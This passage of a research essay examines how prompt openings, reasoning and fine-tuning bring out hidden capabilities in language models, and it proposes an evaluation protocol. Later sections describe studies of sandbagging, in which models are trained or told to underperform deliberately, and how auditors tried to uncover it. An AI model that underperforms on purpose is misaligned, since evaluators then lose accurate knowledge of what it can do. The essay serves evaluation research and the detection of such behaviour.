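Part of the benefit came from the extra tokens alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less. On the first set, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then began to fall. By contrast, the random openings lengthened Olmo-3-7B's responses without improving its mathematics, but Gemini had training in reasoning and the task was different.

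The content of the reasoning mattered more than its length. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from this trace, deleted any that revealed the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, adding the extracted facts to the prompt recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

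The lists work somewhat like the first answer token that Sok and colleagues supplied as a hint, except that the model produces the lists itself. The lists don't add knowledge. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they have stored but can't state directly, and at most about 20% of those they haven't stored.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reason still answer factual questions better when told to think step by step, although they no longer need this instruction for mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning on factual questions can teach them to recall facts better.

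The hints a model writes for itself can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a search engine to check the facts in Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces. On the harder set of questions, traces with only correct facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. Some of this difference arises because hard questions make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, but a smaller gap remained between traces for the same question. In the Cage question, if the model had written 1963, it would have answered "odd" with about as much confidence.

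## What a changed opening can show about capability

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems, but 80% when every response is made to begin with "Okay". The same word can't supply the answers to all the additional problems, so the model's weights must already have supported solving them. If accuracy had stayed at 40%, we could conclude much less about the model's capability, because another opening might still work.

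*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives two definitions that help to explain this asymmetry. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to respond this well. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

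One working prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability, but showing that it lacks the capability requires ruling out every reasonable prompt. The same difficulty applies to openings, since they are also text that comes before the continuation. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token openings, and Wang and colleagues checked at most 500.

### Abilities that a test can miss

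A search can fail to find an opening that helps a model even when one exists. Wang and colleagues' search found none for SmolLM3-3B with the "Solution:" prompt, but when they tried the opening selected for the other prompt, a blank line followed by "The", accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 20.9% to 41.7%.

With Olmo's prompt, the search never proposed "Okay" for SmolLM3, although most of the model's reasoning traces begin with that word. This didn't lower accuracy on MATH-500, which was 51% with the selected opening and 47% with "Okay". On HumanEval, however, "Okay" raised accuracy from 17% to 46%, while the selected opening raised it only to 22%. The search on mathematics problems had therefore missed most of the accuracy gain that an opening could produce on programming problems.

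An unfamiliar prompt can also hide the ability of a model that has had reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table shows two Olmo models that learned with Olmo's own prompt and then faced the "Solution:" prompt:

| Trained model and benchmark | Own prompt, no cue | "Solution:" prompt, no cue | "Solution:" prompt, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B, MATH-500 | 89.7% | 54.3% | 92.4% |
| Olmo-3-32B, GSM8K | 95.0% | 35.8% | 95.2% |
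| Olmo-3-32B, AIME 2024 | about 42% | 18.3% | 55.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 60.5% | 6.3% | 71.7% |

Someone who tested the larger model only with the "Solution:" prompt would conclude that it can solve only about a third of school word problems. On AIME, the model does better with a cue and an unfamiliar prompt than with the prompt it was trained on, so even a respectable score under familiar conditions may be well below what the model can achieve.

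### Sixteen attempts with and without a cue

Pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 responses is correct, helps to distinguish problems that a model rarely solves from problems that it solves unreliably. Wang and colleagues report it alongside the accuracy of single responses:

| Base model and benchmark | Pass@1, no cue | Pass@1, with cue | Pass@16, no cue | Pass@16, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
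| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 51.9% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 7.6% | 21.3% | 24.9% | 43.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B, GSM8K | 7.6% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 95.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B, AIME 2024 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 9.0% |

On MATH-500, the cue makes Olmo-3-7B far more reliable but hardly increases the number of problems it can solve in 16 attempts. About 28% of its uncued responses begin with the cue on their own, so 16 uncued attempts typically include four or five that do. There is also little room for improvement above 94%. AIME 2024 leaves plenty of room, but the gain there is only 5 points, and each score is uncertain by about 8 points.

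Qwen3-14B is different because it rarely starts a response with its cue unprompted. It gives "Alright," a probability of about 4%, so the chance that at least one of 16 ordinary samples starts with it is slightly less than half. Adding the cue raises the number of AIME 2024 problems that the model solves at least once from about 11 to 18 of the 30.

The uncued model can also write "Alright,", and after that word it is exactly the same as the cued model, so the cue did not bring those seven problems within the model's reach. Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time after "Alright," and never otherwise. With the cue, 16 attempts succeed 81% of the time. Without it, the model rarely writes "Alright,", so each attempt has a 0.4% chance. Sixteen attempts then succeed only 6% of the time, and it takes about 420 to reach 81%. A rise in pass@16 therefore means that 16 uncued attempts were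 too few to bring the ability out. Likewise, in the dispute over reinforcement learning, a base model can look incapable only because it was sampled too few times.

SmolLM3's gain on GSM8K is the largest, and probably the easiest to explain. The problems are easy, and without a cue the model often fails to start answering them. If it had a 7.6% chance of solving each problem, it would solve 72% of them within 16 attempts. It actually solves 54.6%, so its chances must vary widely between problems, with some that it fails almost every time. The cue raises pass@16 to 95.7%, close to the 96.9% that the model reaches after reinforcement learning.

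On AIME 2024, by contrast, SmolLM3 solves 9.0% of problems within 16 attempts with the cue and 23.6% after reinforcement learning. Training may have added capability, or a better opening than the cue may exist. The pass@16 figures don't show which explanation is right.

### How a gain can mislead

Someone who uses the answer key to choose openings can pass on information about the answers. Choosing one of 20 openings conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, which is negligible if the same opening is used for all 500 problems of a test. But choosing one of ten branches separately for each question can convey up to 3.3 bits per question. Identifying the correct answer among four options takes only 2 bits, so the answer key could account for the entire score.

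Even a single choice for the whole test inflates the score if the experimenter makes it on the test problems. Suppose that 20 openings all have a true accuracy of 40%, and each gets one try at the same 30 problems. The standard error of each score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) ≈ 0.09

or 9 points. If the errors are independent, the best of 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, so a worthless opening will appear to reach 57%. With 500 problems, the same luck adds only about 4 points. Wang and colleagues avoided this by choosing their cues on separate training problems, and they didn't use the answers to those either.

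A related mistake is to count a question as solved if any branch gets it right. Ten random guesses at a yes-or-no question include the right answer with probability

1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999

The chance that at least one of ten random guesses is right is 94% for a question with four options and 1% for a whole number from 0 to 999, as in AIME. When Wang and Zhou asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, the second branch was "Even" and the third was "Odd", so counting any correct branch would have given the model full marks regardless of its ability. Their 95% accuracy on these questions is meaningful because the program had to select one answer per question, using the model's confidence rather than the answer key.

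An opening can also raise accuracy just by fixing the format of the answers. Accuracy is the share of responses with an answer that the program can grade, multiplied by the share of those answers that are right. If half of a model's responses have gradable answers and 60% of those are right, its accuracy is 30%. If an opening raises the gradable share to 90% and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 54%, although the model reasons no better. The search by Wang and colleagues guards against openings that produce more missing answers, but not against openings that raise accuracy by producing fewer.

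The gains in the trained Olmo models may partly come from the answer format. With the "Solution:" prompt, the grading program looks for a boxed answer or the words "Final answer", but these models were trained to end with a line that starts with "Answer:". The program may therefore have missed correct answers in some of their uncued responses. The smaller model's 6.3% on GSM8K looks especially suspicious. Reading a sample of its failed responses would help settle how much of its gain came from the format.

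Finally, the opening must not help with the task itself. An opening such as "Chicken" would meet this condition. The first token of the correct answer would not, and advice on how to check a solution may also give too much help. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, which was not allowed to give any information about how to solve the task. One password was a string of special tokens that had never been used in the original model's training. Another was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the list of available tools.

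### A short protocol

An experiment that avoids these mistakes could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the opening on separate problems, without using any test answers, and report how many openings the search covered.
2. Use that opening on every test problem. Report the accuracy of single responses, and give any pass@k with and without the opening, next to the score that guessing would reach.
3. Run the same problems with no opening, with several random openings of the same length, and with an ordinary first word of a solution, such as "To".
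4. Repeat the comparison with at least two prompts, one of which contains worked examples.
5. Report how many responses have no gradable answer and how many hit the length limit, and compare accuracies at equal limits. Count refusals separately, since openings also change how often a model refuses.
6. Include problems that are newer than the training data, or generate fresh ones, to reduce the role of recall.
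7. If the opening fails, try others and at least one different method before concluding anything about the model.

The random openings show how any disturbance at the start of a response affects accuracy. The opening "To" shows how much of the gain comes from merely starting a solution. Wang and colleagues ran most of these controls on Olmo-3-7B, so the evidence for that model is stronger than for the others.

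Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities face the same problem with higher stakes, because an ability they miss may appear after release. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, guidance from the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore recommends evaluating models at the upper limit of their abilities. Its elicitation methods range from careful prompts to access to external tools.

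*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites tests by the evaluation organisation METR in which changing the elicitation setup affected performance on some agentic tasks much more than changing the model version did. The paper calls a capability claim that omits its elicitation setup "really just a claim about a testing configuration". By that standard, "Olmo-3-7B solves 42% of MATH-500" is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt and sampling settings and states that no cue was used.

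An evaluator can also overestimate a model by treating its real failures as spurious, as METR's *autonomy evals guide* notes in older advice on testing. Someone who blames every wrong answer on a bad opening would make this mistake. The last step of the protocol is to run more tests after a failure, and if the model fails those too, a lack of ability becomes more likely but remains unproven.

### Methods tested on models with a hidden ability

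Nobody knows the upper limit of an ordinary model's ability, so nobody can tell how close a method comes to reaching it. Researchers get around this by deliberately hiding an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model on ordinary prompts and to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. In mathematics, for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate one with a billion parameters. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

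Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, worked well. On tasks with long responses, such as mathematics and programming, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many there were. Without good demonstrations, reinforcement learning still often recovered most of the ability if a program could recognise good answers.

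Taylor and colleagues made the task harder by adding an opponent. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (concealed their abilities), and a second team had to find those two. At first, the second team could prompt the models but not train them. It tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, but classified only one of the five models correctly. Unrelated prompts also improved the honest models, and one sandbagging model gained less from prompting than some honest ones did.

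A gain after a new prompt or opening shows that a model could do better, but not why it had done worse. Olmo-3-7B had learned to begin its responses in other ways, so its jump in performance after "Okay" is not a sign that it was holding back.

When the second team was allowed to train the models, training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of a sandbagging model. A later analysis found the same for the other sandbagging model, which the team had not had time to train on the one task where it hid its ability. But training could also raise scores above the level a model had been hiding. On a set of computer-security puzzles, one model gained about 35 points from a single demonstration, compared with only 13 from the password. An honest model gained 10 points on difficult science questions. In noughts and crosses, training took most models close to 100%, because the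 computer opponent always played the same way and the demonstration contained a winning sequence of moves.

That last case is the fine-tuning equivalent of an opening that gives away the answer. A demonstration contains far more information than "Okay" does, so it can bring out abilities that no short opening can, but it can also teach the model something new. Success after fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence of what the model could already do. Wang and Zhou make a similar objection to elaborate prompts, which build in human knowledge of the task. They argue that on complex artificial tasks, worked examples partly teach the model how to solve the problem, and the model mostly copies their format.

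A direct comparison of methods comes from Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They told four models to answer questions wrongly and then tried to recover the right answers. Their prefilled opening was a phrase that committed the model to stating the correct answer, so unlike "Okay" it had a relevant meaning, although it was the same for every question and gave no answer away. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, used four demonstrations. These are the results on MMLU, a test with four options per question:

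| Model | Told to answer wrongly | With prefilled phrase | With five examples | After low-rank fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 30.8% | 15.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 67.8% | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 42.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% | 74.5% |

The same kind of opening adds 40 points in one model and takes away 5 in another. An evaluator who tried only the phrase on GPT-OSS-20B would have found no hidden ability, yet fine-tuning that model gains 13 points. In Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning did worse than both the phrase and the examples, and its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 11 points over five runs.

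Llama scored 16.5% before any intervention, while random guessing would get 25%. A model that scores this low must recognise many of the right answers in order to avoid them. A score clearly below chance on a test with fixed options is therefore evidence of ability, even without a changed opening.

Methods can also interfere with each other. Niyigaba and colleagues switched off selected attention heads (the parallel units within each attention layer) at the last token of the prompt. In Mistral-24B, this raised accuracy to 53.0% without an opening but only to 36.8% with the prefilled phrase. Adding an opening to a method that already works may therefore make the test less sensitive.

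When the suppression came from training rather than an instruction, the methods ranked differently again. In a password-locked Mistral base model, accuracy reached 57.0% with the phrase and 39.2% with low-rank fine-tuning. In an instruction-tuned Mistral whose training had also altered its internal representations to resist elicitation, accuracy was 25.4% with the phrase and 34.0% with fine-tuning. Because the ranking varies across these cases, no single method can settle what a model can do.

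These experiments are a harder case than a base model that merely starts badly, because someone deliberately made the models perform poorly. They also don't show how well a content-free opening would work. The search by Wang and colleagues could be run on a password-locked model, and comparing the results with the model's performance when given the password would show how much of the hidden ability the selected opening recovered. The search might well fail, because it favors consistent answers, and a model that reliably imitates a weaker one may be consistently wrong.

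### Testing models behind a commercial interface

An outside evaluator can carry out only as much of the protocol as the provider allows. Fixing the opening requires prefilling. Branching and the search for likely openings also require access to the most probable first tokens. Anyone with the weights of Olmo 3 or Qwen3 can do all of this, but commercial services vary, and some Claude models reject prefilled responses.

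An evaluator who cannot prefill a response can ask the model in the prompt to begin with "Okay", but this is a different experiment because it adds an instruction, which the model may not follow. If the model writes a long reasoning trace before the visible answer, and the evaluator can control only the first word of that answer, the change comes too late to affect the reasoning. The evaluator can still sample many responses, but will find a rare opening only by luck. An outside evaluator's failure to bring out an ability in a closed model is therefore especially weak evidence that the ability is missing. The provider is usually in a much better position to check.
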